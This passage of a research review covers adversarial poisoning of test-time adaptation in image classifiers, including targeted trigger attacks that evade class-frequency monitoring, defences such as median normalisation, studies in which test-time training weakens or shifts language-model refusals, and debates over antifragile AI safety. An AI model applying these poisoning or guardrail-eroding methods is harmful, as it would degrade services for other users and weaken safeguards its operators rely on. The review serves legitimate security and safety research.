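Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to show that this attack works on real networks. Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

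In each trial, the researchers picked one untouched image and one wrong label at random, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the image that label. They tested six methods, including Tent and simply re-estimating the statistics, on batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, attacks with 5 hostile images per batch succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the method, and attacks with 10 succeeded in 93% to 99%. The smaller CIFAR-10-C images were harder to attack, and attacks with 40 hostile images succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials.

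Most of these attacks worked through the normalisation statistics alone. Updating the weights as well gave little protection, lowering the success rate by less than seven percentage points with 10 hostile images on ImageNet-C. The attacks also worked when the attacker could make only barely visible changes to the images, though near-certain success then took about 32 hostile images per batch instead of 16.

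An attacker may instead want to degrade the service for everyone. With 20 hostile images per batch, Tent's error on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 45% to 75%.

### Less access, less damage

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that few real attackers would have this much access. A cloud service keeps its current weights private, and its customers can't see each other's uploads. The attacker in their study knows the original model, which is often a public download, but sees only its own inputs and the service's answers to them. It also has to submit those inputs while the service is running, mixed in with other users' inputs.

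Under these rules, a modified version of Wu and colleagues' attack did much less harm. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised Tent's error from 19.7% to 26.0%, and that of six other methods by at most 1.4 points. Su and colleagues then designed attacks to suit the rules. The table gives error on other users' images under whichever attack did the most damage, when the attacker's inputs were spread evenly through the stream.

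| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8% | Unaffected | 82.1% | Unaffected |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

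Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the risk. The results for CoTTA and ROID support this conclusion, but on CIFAR-10-C the attack left Tent far less accurate than the source model. On ImageNet-C, every adapted model still beat the source model while under attack, so the attack removed only part of the benefit of adaptation.

These are average error rates, though. A service could have a respectable average and still misclassify the one image that an attacker cares about.

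### Attacks on selected images

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a targeted attack under similarly restricted access. It assumes that the attacker knows the original model but does not know the adaptation method and cannot see other users' inputs. The attack affects only images that carry a certain mark, or trigger, such as a small patch. For example, a truck with a certain sticker might be classified as a car while the service continues to recognise other trucks.

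The attacker's own inputs must be in the same batch as the images marked with the trigger. In the main tests, 5% of the images carried the trigger, and the model gave those images the attacker's chosen label 67% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, trigger and adaptation method. Without an attack, the rate was below 4%. Earlier attacks, run in their original form, never exceeded 9% in this setting.

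Earlier targeted attacks tend to push many unmarked images towards the same label, and an operator could notice the surge in that class. This attack kept the mix of predicted classes much closer to normal, so an operator who watches only class frequencies could miss it. On two other measures of disturbance, however, one of the weaker attacks was harder to notice.

### Defences and their costs

A single extreme value can move a mean as far as an attacker likes, so one remedy is to use the median, the middle value in a sorted list. In the example above, the hostile image moves the median only from 2.0 to 2.2, so three of the four trucks stay positive and the faintest is at zero. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove that the median can move only a limited distance as long as hostile inputs make up less than half of the batch.

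Park and colleagues tested MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with a median, against an attacker who knew the model, the defence and the whole batch. With 20 hostile images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, targeted attacks on a model that re-estimated its normalization statistics succeeded 97.8% of the time with the mean and 0.4% with the median. Without an attack, the median raised error from 66.6% to 69.6%. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but protected less well, and attacks with 40 hostile images still succeeded 19% of the time. MedBN still uses an average to measure spread. When Park and colleagues tried a median there too, accuracy dropped substantially.

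A later attack by Nguyen and Nguyen still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN, although their attacker had less information. They attribute much of MedBN's apparent strength to the difficulty of computing an attack directly against a median, since small changes to most images don't move it. Their attacker avoids this problem by preparing the images against the original network, and those images also work against MedBN. The two papers use different networks and attack goals, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a low success rate against one kind of attack doesn't guarantee a low rate against others.

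Another option is to blend the training statistics with those from the batch, as Schneider and colleagues had done to cope with small batches. Wu and colleagues found that giving the training statistics 60% of the weight reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C only slightly. Combining this blend with a source model trained to resist adversarial images cut the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20%, though attackers could still overcome the combined defense by using more images.

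Filters that discard uncertain predictions provide much less protection, because an attacker can make images that the model classifies confidently. In Park and colleagues' tests, 20% of the images in each batch were hostile before filtering, and at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were hostile. SAR's search for flat regions of the loss doesn't help much either, because it protects against large gradients and the hostile images produced small ones.

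Su and colleagues added defences to entropy minimisation one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the error under two attacks, one using images the model tends to classify confidently and the other using images it classifies with low confidence. The source model's error was 43.8%.

| Defences | Confident attack | Uncertain attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
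| Entropy filter and altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Both, plus slowly averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Random restoration of weights only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

Using altered copies of each image and slow averages nearly eliminated the damage. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to process several versions of each image. Slow averages can also delay adaptation to a real shift. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on CoTTA, which uses both methods, initially succeeded only 13% of the time, but a simple change to the attacker's images raised that to about 41%.

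Random restoration helped on its own but added nothing when combined with the other defences. Resets in general are most useful against attacks that build up over time, and can't stop one that works through the statistics of the current batch. When Park and colleagues attacked Tent only once, after a run of clean batches, the targeted attack succeeded 72% of the time. When they attacked every batch, it succeeded 74% of the time, so accumulated damage to the weights contributed very little.

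### Can adaptation defend a model?

Some researchers have hoped that adaptation could protect a model against adversarial images. The model might use the image it receives to undo the attacker's changes, or to adjust itself before answering.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of such defences for image classifiers. None improved significantly on fixed defences under careful evaluation. Some weakened the underlying model while increasing the computation needed for each prediction.

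The results of these tests depend heavily on how the attacker prepares the images. If the attacker designs them against the fixed model, adaptation changes the model before the images take effect, and the defence can look strong for that reason alone. A fairer test lets the attacker account for the adaptation.

Interest has since moved to vision-language models such as CLIP, which are highly vulnerable without a defence. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, modify TPT's objective, the entropy of the average prediction across copies of an image. That entropy has two parts:

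entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement between copies.

In the earlier MEMO example, where one copy looked like a truck and the other like a bus, disagreement accounts for just over half of the total. R-TPT keeps the first part and drops the disagreement, which the R-TPT paper found to cause conflicts under attack. This is probably because cropping removes the attacker's alteration from some copies but not others, so forcing the copies to agree could spread the error to the good ones. *SS-TPT* (2026) notes that R-TPT also combines the copies' predictions according to how reliable they seem. SS-TPT measures the quality of each copy more explicitly, so that it needs fewer copies.

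R-TPT's large gain on adversarial images in the TTA-VLM benchmark was measured on images designed to fool CLIP without adaptation. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports a further gain of 5.0 points over R-TPT with one version of CLIP, and a small improvement on ordinary images. It is unclear how much of these large gains over an undefended model would survive an attacker who plans for the adaptation, since earlier defences failed against such attackers.

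R-TPT can also greatly reduce accuracy under ordinary shifts. It did so on ImageNet-C in Huang and colleagues' tests, so an operator who installed it for security could lose most of the model's accuracy in bad weather.

### Harmful prompts and language models

Hostile prompts could change which requests a language model refuses. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on competition mathematics questions with TTRL, which rewards answers that match the majority vote. The researchers then added harmful prompts to the stream, equal in number to 60% of the mathematics questions, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to other prompts of the same kind.

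The models usually became safer. Across five models and three sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose from 82% to 94% in the other. Khattar and colleagues explain this as amplification, in which a model learns to do more of what it already mostly does, whether that is refusing or complying.

That account doesn't fit every case. The smallest model gave harmful answers to 74% of one set of prompts at the start and 0% at the end. Another explanation in the paper may cover this. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful answers vary, so refusals produce a clearer majority. A minority of refusals could then win the vote.

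The added safety came with lower accuracy in mathematics. In all 15 cases, accuracy was between 1.5 and 14 points lower than after ordinary TTRL, and in eight of them it was lower than before any test-time training. Some models also began giving stock replies to unrelated questions.

The effect on safety also depends on the prompts. Training on mathematics alone caused little consistent change in the rate of harmful answers. Adding harmless instruction-following prompts raised the rate in all three models tested, and prompts designed to exploit TTRL raised it more. Removing openly harmful requests may therefore not preserve a model's refusals, and Khattar and colleagues report that simple filtering was not enough.

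Discarding the changes after each request does not fully solve the problem either. It protects the next user, but the model has already answered the current request with the changes in place. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that even temporary adaptation can weaken a language model's refusals.

### Where the risk is serious

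The risk is greatest for services that accept inputs from strangers and adapt to them together, especially if the attacker can download the original model. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) raises similar concerns about federated personalisation, in which many users' devices adapt a model they trained jointly. A roadside camera with its own model is less exposed, because an attacker would have to put something in front of the lens rather than upload an image file.

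An attacker poses little risk to other users of an image classifier that adapts to one input and then resets. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their study because each prediction is independent of the others. An attacker can still alter the image being classified, as with any model. Resetting after each batch doesn't give the same protection if the batch mixes images from different users.

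A shared service could instead keep a separate adapted copy of the model for each customer and never mix different customers' images in a batch. The extra copies would take little memory for methods that change only the normalisation layers. But each copy would learn from fewer images, so customers who send few images would gain less accuracy from adaptation.

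## What would it mean for a system to gain from disturbance?

Adaptation, as described so far, limits damage, as when the camera in fog recovers some of the accuracy it lost. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, popularised the word "antifragile" in his 2012 book of that name to describe things that improve when disturbed. Researchers have since defined the word in several ways, which differ on what has to improve and whether anything has to learn.

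### Uneven doses

Taleb's own mathematics concerns the shape of a response. Let f(x) be the benefit of a dose x, and compare two doses of 1 with a dose of 0 followed by a dose of 2. The total dose is the same. If f(x) = x², the uneven doses give an average benefit of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, compared with 1 for the steady doses. If f(x) = √x, they average (0 + 1.41)/2 = 0.71, compared with 1. The x² curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards, so the gain from increasing the dose by one unit is larger than the loss from decreasing it by one unit. The √x curve is concave, so the loss is larger.

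Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, measure the difference between uneven and even doses as

F(x, λ) = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x),

where λ is the size of the swing. In the example, F is +1 for x² and −0.29 for √x. For small swings, F is about λ²/2 times the second derivative of f, the rate at which the slope changes. (The paper prints this approximation with a minus sign, which contradicts its own definition.)

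Taleb and West's main application is cancer treatment. Suppose a tumour grows at a rate of 0.1 a week with no drug, stays the same size at a dose of 1, and shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a week at a dose of 2. Two weeks at a dose of 1 leave it unchanged. A week at 0 and a week at 2 multiply its size by exp(0.1 − 0.3) = 0.82, so it ends 18% smaller on the same total dose. They cite a study in living organisms in which weekly doses of one kind of drug reduced tumours more than daily doses with the same total. But dose-response curves are often S-shaped, convex at low doses and concave at high ones, so a schedule that helps in one range can do harm in another.

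A system can benefit from variability in Taleb's sense without learning. Suppose the roadside camera is 90% accurate in clear air, 60% in moderate fog and 50% in fog twice as dense. If clear air and dense fog alternate, its average accuracy is 70%, compared with 60% in steady moderate fog. But its weights never change, so exposure to fog doesn't improve how it handles fog later.

### Surviving first

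Taleb also requires more than a benefit that curves upward over one range. If the benefit of a dose x is x² up to a dose of 3, but a dose of 4 is fatal, then doses of 0 and 2 do more good on average than a steady dose of 1, but raising the larger dose to 4 kills the patient. Taleb and West therefore say that antifragility holds only over a limited range and for one source of variation, and that something must limit the worst losses, because "to do well one must first survive".

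Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, begin with the fragile case. One hard blow harms a coffee cup more than many light ones that add up to the same force. They argue that this must be true because light knocks are so common that the cup would otherwise have broken already. Likewise, about 8,000 tiny earthquakes occur each day, and buildings could not stand if an earthquake's damage were proportional to its strength.

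They define fragility as the sensitivity of serious losses to the spread of outcomes:

fragility = ∂ξ/∂s,

where s is the average shortfall below a normal level and ξ is the part of that average due to shortfalls beyond a threshold K. Suppose a shipment of fish arrives two hours early or two hours late with equal probability, and delays beyond three hours spoil it. Counting early arrivals as zero, the average delay s is one hour, and no part of it comes from spoiling delays, so ξ is 0. If the spread doubles to four hours each way, both s and ξ become two hours. Serious delay has risen by two hours and average delay by one, so the fragility over that range is 2.

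Taleb and Douady prove that a response that is concave over the range of losses adds fragility. An engineer can therefore test for fragility by checking whether doubling a stress more than doubles the harm, without knowing how often such stresses occur.

Antifragility requires large gains to grow with variability and large losses to stay limited. It is therefore not simply the opposite of fragility, and Taleb and Douady say that measuring it takes at least two numbers. A system with frequent large gains and frequent large losses still counts as fragile.

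One of their examples of antifragility is natural selection, because a volatile environment favours robust species and eliminates the others. The eliminated species gain nothing, so it matters whose gain is being measured. Similarly, a developer might learn a great deal from a model that fails badly and replace it with a better one, without the failed model improving.

### Robots that find new plans

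Engineers of autonomous systems needed definitions about behaviour over time. Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018), in *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, consider a machine that reaches goals by planning a sequence of actions. A hazard, such as an oil spill in a wheeled robot's path, can push the machine into an unplanned state. They classify plans by what happens next:

- a fragile plan passes through a state where a hazard can leave the machine with no way to reach its goal
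- a robust plan avoids every state where a hazard can occur
- a resilient plan may meet a hazard, but another plan always leads from there to the goal

A system is antifragile to a set of hazards if, whenever it is fragile to them, it eventually becomes robust or resilient to them. Read literally, this definition includes a system that was never fragile. It also does not specify whether the system improves only against the hazard that occurred or against related ones too.

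The robot improves by enabling actions that its designers supplied but hid from the planner. Hiding them saves computation until a hazard makes them necessary. This is a sensible design, but the designers set its limits in advance. If none of the hidden actions helps with the oil, the robot needs outside support.

At a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, one group defined antifragility more broadly as a system's ability to improve its own resilience while running. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, by Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, reports the discussions. Another group, using a hospital robot as its example, measured resilience by how far the number of patients served per hour falls after a disruption and how long it takes to settle. Antifragility is then the change in resilience from one period to the next, or informally its "first derivative".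 If the robot needs 40 minutes to recover from a typical disruption in March and 20 in April, its resilience has improved. Each period must be long enough to include a statistically useful number of disruptions.

Under this definition, a system can be antifragile before it is resilient. For example, a robot that crashes badly every day would qualify if its crashes became slightly less severe each month. Taleb's requirement that losses stay limited would exclude it.

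### Regret that grows more slowly than change

Regret appeared earlier as the total excess error over a stream. Dynamic regret compares the cost of a system's decisions with a benchmark that can change at every step:

R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ).

Here ℓₜ is the cost function at time t, aₜ is the system's decision and uₜ is the benchmark decision. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) calls a system antifragile if its dynamic regret is a strictly concave function of V, the total amount of change in the environment. The order of antifragility, K, is the number of steps conditions stay the same between changes. Order 1, where conditions may change at every step, is the hardest.

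Suppose regret is √V, where V is the amount of change. Regret is 10 with 100 units of change and 20 with 400, so four times as much change only doubles it. Jin requires the function never to be negative, and a concave function that is never negative over an unlimited range cannot decrease. Under this definition, more change can therefore lower regret per unit of change, but never total regret.

Such a system does gain from uneven change, for the same reason as in the dosing example. If one month brings no change and the next brings 200 units, average regret is (0 + 14.1)/2 = 7.1, compared with 10 for two months of 100 units each. This connects Jin's definition to Taleb's. Jin, however, regards the two as complementary, since Taleb and Douady's definition concerns the distribution of a single random variable and his own concerns decisions over time.

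Even this weaker property may be unattainable in the worst case. Existing guarantees often have the form V^α · T^(1−α) over T steps, with α between 0 and 1. If the world changes by a fixed amount at every step, V is proportional to T, so the guarantee grows linearly with V and is not concave. Other results show that no method can keep up with shifts that an adversary or a random process makes unpredictable. Jin replies that real environments have structure. A system whose camera cycles through clear air, fog and snow could learn three conditions, and its regret would then depend on the number of conditions, not on how often the weather switches. He concedes that such methods fall short when new conditions keep arriving, and warns that assuming predictability can exclude the surprises that an antifragile system is supposed to handle.

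### The gap between a model and the world

A year later, a paper that Jin wrote with Hyunin Lee used a different definition. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should adopt an antifragile perspective, and they begin with the difference between the world and what an AI system or its developers believe about it. They describe both as Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, with a probability for each transition and a reward along the way. Let M be the true process and M† the perceived one. The robustness gap is

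Δ = V(π*) − V(π†),

where π* is the best policy for the true world, π† is the policy that looks best in the perceived one, and V is a policy's value in the true world.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a road worth 8 or a bridge worth 10, but the bridge collapses once in 100 crossings, for a loss of 2,000. The bridge's true expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1. A robot that considers a collapse impossible takes the bridge, and the gap between the road's value and the bridge's true value is 8 − (−10.1) = 18.1. More practice inside the robot's mistaken model will not help, because the bridge never collapses there. Jin and Lee call such a large gap a black swan event, after Taleb's term for rare and severe surprises.

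They describe improvement as two loops. In the fast loop, the system tries N policies within its current picture of the world, and its average gap over these tries is Δ(t). In the slow loop, developers or the wider research community revise the picture itself when new failures come to light. Average dynamic regret over T revisions is

R(T) = (1/T) · Σ Δ(t).

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows and fragile if R(T) rises. If the gaps after successive revisions are 18, 12 and 6, the average gap R(T) falls from 18 to 15 to 12, so the system is antifragile.

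However, the average can fall for other reasons. Jin and Lee's abstract describes a capacity that grows "over repeated exposures", but the formal definition doesn't mention exposure or stress. A camera that steadily closes its gap by learning from ordinary traffic in good weather would meet the definition. So could a camera that learns nothing. For example, its gap might be 20 in fog and 2 in clear air. If two foggy months precede two clear ones, the average goes 20, 20, 14, 11, falling only because the weather cleared.

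A running average can also hide recent decline. Monthly gaps of 30, 10, 12 and 14 give running averages of 30, 20, 17.3 and 16.5, which keep falling even though the gap has grown since the second month. We also can only estimate the gap, because nobody knows the best policy for the true world. Jin and Lee suggest using simulations, evidence from rare failures and statistical estimates of uncertainty, or a comparison with the best model feasible in practice.

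They also claim to show that black swan events are inevitable in complex systems, but their theorems establish something weaker. No gap arises with only two states or a single step. With at least three states and two steps, "one can construct" a perceived world in which the best-looking policy is catastrophic in the true world. This does not show that any particular developer misperceives the world in this way, and a developer who perceives it accurately has a gap of zero.

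A corollary gives a lower bound on the gap:

Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε).

Here the perceived and true values of the chosen policy differ by at least c, and those of the truly best policy by at most ε. The chosen policy looks better than the truly best one by at most δ. For the bridge, c is 20.1, ε is 0 and δ is 2, so the bound is 18.1, which equals the gap computed above. The bound is correct, but it is positive only if c is large, so it assumes that a serious misjudgement occurs, when the question is whether one must.

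Jin and Lee's better evidence is historical. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that physical objects could, and then that tampered training data could plant hidden triggers. Many experts had considered each attack impractical until someone demonstrated it. This history makes further surprises likely, which is enough to support most of Jin and Lee's practical argument.

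### Exposure gain

What these definitions lack is a comparison with what would have happened without the disturbance. Exposure gain is a yardstick devised for this reference, not an established measure, and it supplies that comparison:

exposure gain = performance of the exposed copy on new disturbances − performance of an undisturbed copy on the same disturbances.

The two copies start out identical, use the same learning method and receive the same amount of data, but only one copy's data include disturbances. The final test uses disturbances that neither copy has seen before.

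Suppose several identical cameras spend a month in fog while another spends it in clear weather, and snow is the new disturbance. The accuracies below are invented.

| Camera | Clear | Fog | Snow | Exposure gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any camera before the trial | 90% | 60% | 55% | |
| Undisturbed copy | 91% | 62% | 58% | |
| Recovers when the fog lifts | 91% | 62% | 58% | 0 |
| Gets better at fog | 91% | 80% | 58% | 0 |
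| Specialises too far in fog | 85% | 83% | 50% | −8 points |
| Gains more generally | 91% | 78% | 66% | +8 points |

The recovering camera is three points better in snow than before the trial, but the copy that never saw fog improved just as much, so the improvement came from ordinary learning. The camera that gets better at fog has learned something useful, and it would satisfy Mujumdar and colleagues' definition if fog were the hazard, but it is no better prepared for snow. Only the last camera has gained from disturbance in the sense that people hoping for antifragile AI usually mean.

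This design has some support in the literature. Jin writes that observing a single trajectory of a system cannot establish antifragility, and calls for controlled experiments at several levels of stress. Dagstuhl participants listed the generality of what a system learns as a possible metric. Mujumdar and colleagues note that exercise strengthens a muscle for many tasks unrelated to the exercise, which is roughly what a positive exposure gain would look like.

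The result depends heavily on which disturbances count as new. A camera trained on one kind of blur may do better on another because the two are alike, so a claim of general gain needs tests on several dissimilar disturbances. If the cameras keep adapting during the test, the result also combines what they learned beforehand with how fast they adapt. A tester would therefore want to measure them once with their weights frozen and again with adaptation switched on. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

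Exposure gain leaves out the errors made during the exposure. The last camera may have misclassified thousands of trucks during its month in fog. Exposure gain is also an average, so it needs a second figure for the worst failures, as Taleb and Douady's definition would require.

### Why safety researchers want it

Jin and Lee start their case for antifragile AI safety with the fact that tests become outdated. Developers test a model against known attacks and conditions, but after it is deployed, people look for new attacks. Jin and Lee say prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards often appear within days of the safeguards being updated. A model that passed every test in January may therefore be vulnerable in February, even though it has not changed.

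Rare events are another reason. A disaster with a 10% chance each year is easy to miss in a year of testing, but if the years are independent, it has an 88% chance of happening at least once in 20 years. A developer who keeps accepting the risk because each year looks safe will probably face the disaster eventually.

They also argue that systems without regular challenges lose the ability to handle surprises. This argument is less convincing for a model with fixed weights, which cannot weaken from disuse the way a muscle does. The argument makes more sense for a model whose developers keep training it on a narrow task, or for an organisation that stops looking for failures.

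Jin and Lee's remedy is to seek out small, recoverable failures. Developers would test systems in simulators and sandboxes (isolated environments where mistakes do no outside damage), collect near misses, release updates to a few users first, and add each new failure to the tests that later versions must pass. They also suggest a shared public register of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software.

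Many developers already use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, and then train the model on the failures they find. Jin and Lee argue that this tends to fix one weakness at a time between versions. An antifragile system should generalise from each failure to related ones, so that new vulnerabilities appear less often. This is the most testable part of their position. If testers with a constant budget find as many new kinds of failure in the tenth version as in the first, the developer has only been fixing individual weaknesses.

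The examples from nature support the argument less well. Jin and Lee mention vaccination, muscle growth and bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Antibiotics kill most of the bacteria, even though the population becomes resistant. Vaccines and exercise work because the body has evolved mechanisms that respond to those particular stresses, and a neural network has no such mechanism unless somebody builds one.

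A related proposal at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is worded more cautiously. In *Position*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (not the group that introduced test-time training) call for AI that is resistant to known threats and resilient to unforeseen ones. They, too, are inspired by biological immunity. They would combine fast and slow safety models with a "safety wind tunnel", which would test the system with simulated attacks and continually feed back the results so that safety develops alongside capability. Resilience requires only recovery, so a system could meet that part of the goal with an exposure gain of zero.

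### Failures that teach nothing

The most serious objection is that some failures leave nobody able to learn from them. A power grid can recover from a small fault that an AI controller causes, and engineers can study it. A failure that destroys the grid's main transformers, or kills people, is not an acceptable way to learn. Jin and Lee agree, and say they want stress only within safety constraints, with conventional robustness as a safety net. Jin adds that natural disturbances may already provide enough to learn from without anyone creating more.

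This answers the charge of recklessness but leaves a gap. Developers build simulators from their own picture of the world, and black swans are events that picture leaves out. If the delivery robot's designers believe that the bridge cannot fail, it will not fail in their simulator. Near misses and outside testers can reveal some omissions. For the rest, small, safe failures prepare a system for large, unfamiliar ones only if what it learns carries over, which is an empirical question. Jin also acknowledges that nobody has a dependable way to find the right amount of stress in safety-critical work, enough for the system to learn from but not enough to be dangerous.

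Models that adapt to unlabelled streams can also drift or collapse, and attackers can steer them. Jin and Lee propose monitoring for drift, fallback modes and periodic reviews. These safeguards fit the slow loop, in which people examine a revision before releasing it. But they describe the ideal in an appendix as continuous and possibly automated adaptation, in contrast to update cycles that depend on people. The closer a system comes to that ideal, the less chance people have to catch a bad update before it takes effect. Jin and Lee acknowledge in their impact statement that it is uncertain how highly adaptive AI might evolve, particularly if its goals do not match human values.

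Fixed systems are easier to certify because the system in use is the one inspectors tested. Jin and Lee reply that a simpler certificate isn't worthwhile if it ignores rare catastrophes, and that confidence in an old certificate can itself be dangerous. But an operator can respond to an ageing certificate by retesting a fixed model and replacing it if it fails, so the certificate's age alone doesn't show that the model should change while in use. Jin notes that deliberately stressing a system may break existing regulations, and the Dagstuhl participants were unsure how to keep a system safe after it changes itself. Testers would need evidence that the system has become better at handling situations nobody had specified, and the participants listed getting this evidence as an unsolved problem.

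## Do any learning systems become more robust from disturbance?

Measuring exposure gain cleanly requires a second, undisturbed copy of the system, which published experiments rarely include. The claimed cases can still be sorted by whether performance rose after the exposure, whether it rose on new disturbances or only on those the system had already met, and where the corrective information came from. The source matters because a disturbance alone does not reveal the right answers.

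### Meeting the same corruptions twenty times

Lim and colleagues ran one of the longest tests of adaptation without labels under repeated exposure. They took the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which an unadapted ResNet-50 gets fewer than 10% of images right, and cycled each method through them 20 times. They did the same with four domains from ImageNet-D109, a 109-class dataset whose domains are image styles, such as paintings and sketches. The table gives accuracy on the first and last visits.

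| Method | Corruptions, visit 1 | Corruptions, visit 20 | Styles, visit 1 | Styles, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 3.08% | 3.08% | 32.52% | 32.52% |
| ETA | 30.64% | 35.80% | 41.24% | 34.21% |
| CoTTA | 18.78% | 37.22% | 41.76% | 40.55% |
| PeTTA | 11.91% | 12.40% | 39.56% | 42.69% |
| ROID | 35.32% | 38.02% | 46.02% | 46.17% |
| ROID with periodic full resets | 35.60% | 35.75% | 46.07% | 45.62% |
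| ROID with selective resets | 35.66% | 42.96% | 46.13% | 46.32% |

On the corruptions, ROID with selective resets (the ASR method, which usually restores only some layers) gained 7.3 points of accuracy after exposure, without using labels. Most of the gain came by the fifth visit, when accuracy had reached 41.03%. Plain ROID gained 2.7 points and stayed level from the fifth visit on.

On the styles, selective resets added only 0.2 points. ETA, which had improved with repetition on the other set, lost 7 points with repetition on this one. Lim and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of classes makes lopsided predictions more common, which could cause an early collapse.

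The size of a rise also depends on how badly a method starts. CoTTA gained 18 points on the corruptions, more than any other method in the table, but it began nearly 17 points behind ROID and finished slightly behind it. A method that learns slowly, needing many visits to do what another does in one, will show a large rise.

Periodic resets discard most of what the model learns, but comparing only the first and last visits makes it look as if they prevent any gain, partly because of when the resets happen. The cycle has 5,000 images per corruption, so with batches of 64 a visit takes a little over 300 batches, and a reset every 1,000 batches comes about once every three visits. By this arithmetic, the sixth reset falls almost exactly at the start of visit 20, so the final score mostly reflects a freshly restored model. Accuracy averaged 37.18% over all 20 visits, 1.6 points above the first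 visit. The same arithmetic puts the first reset in the fourth visit, and in a variant of the test where conditions changed at irregular times, accuracy did drop at the fourth transition, from 36.91% to 34.00%.

ASR uses a penalty to recover earlier learning. Without it, accuracy still rose from 35.35% to 41.19%, so most of the gain probably comes from the layers that partial resets leave alone. The weights a model stores also matter. When Lim and colleagues delayed ETA's resets slightly longer than ASR would, damaged weights entered the average that the penalty relies on, and accuracy stayed at about 28% for all 20 visits.

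The rise from 35.66% to 42.96% may not mean that disturbance made the model more robust. The main results test the model only on disturbances it had already met, and they do not compare it with a copy that spent the same number of batches on undisturbed images. If each cycle repeats the same images as well as the same corruptions, as seems likely, the model may also be getting used to those particular 20,000 images.

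An older test, in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, used driving scenes in which every part of the picture had to be labeled. The paper reports running Tent through the same four driving conditions ten times without a reset. Tent's score, a percentage for how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged about 57 over the four conditions in the first round and 48 in the last, so repetition alone does not guarantee improvement. The paper also reports that the improvement from its own method, CoTTA, grows over time. The absolute scores matter more, though, because a method's lead can grow when the method it is compared with gets worse.

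Khattar and colleagues' experiment with harmful prompts comes closest to comparing a disturbed system with an undisturbed copy. Language models exposed to these prompts usually became safer, while those trained only on mathematics changed little. But the exposed models also received extra data, and the test used only more prompts of the same kind.

### Does adapting to one corruption help with another?

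Several studies have tested whether adapting a model to some shifts helps it on others. They usually adapt the model to ten ImageNet-C corruptions (the noises, the blurs, snow, frost and fog), freeze it, and test it on the other five (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

In *Family Matters*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a vision transformer, using many existing methods and several versions of their own. Like ranked entropy minimisation, their method trains a model to predict consistently across masked copies of an image. The versions differ only in what they hide. One hides a single square block, another hides scattered pixels, and others treat the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and delete some of them.

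The version that hides a block had the lowest average error on the five unseen corruptions, 41.3%, compared with 49.4% for the source model. The results for individual corruptions are weaker evidence of transfer than this average. The last column below is an average computed from the published error rates.

| Method | All five unseen | Contrast alone | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
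| Source model | 49.4% | 91.1% | 39.1% |
| Tent | 46.9% | 88.5% | 36.6% |
| SAR | 44.1% | 79.7% | 35.2% |
| RoTTA | 41.7% | 64.6% | 35.9% |
| Ranked entropy minimisation | 41.9% | 60.2% | 37.4% |
| Masking a block | 41.3% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Masking scattered pixels | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Block masking cut the error on low-contrast images by 35 points, which accounts for about 85% of its average gain. On the other four corruptions its gain averaged 1.6 points, and on JPEG compression it did slightly worse than the source model. Contrast is also a doubtful example of a new disturbance, because fog lowers contrast and the models had already adapted to fog. Without contrast, SAR is the best method in the table, with a gain of 3.9 points.

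The pattern on the smaller CIFAR-10-C images was similar. Block masking lowered error on low-contrast images from 49.7% to 7.5%, but raised it on pixelated images from 24.7% to 31.0%. After ten disturbances, a model can therefore be more robust to one new disturbance and less robust to another.

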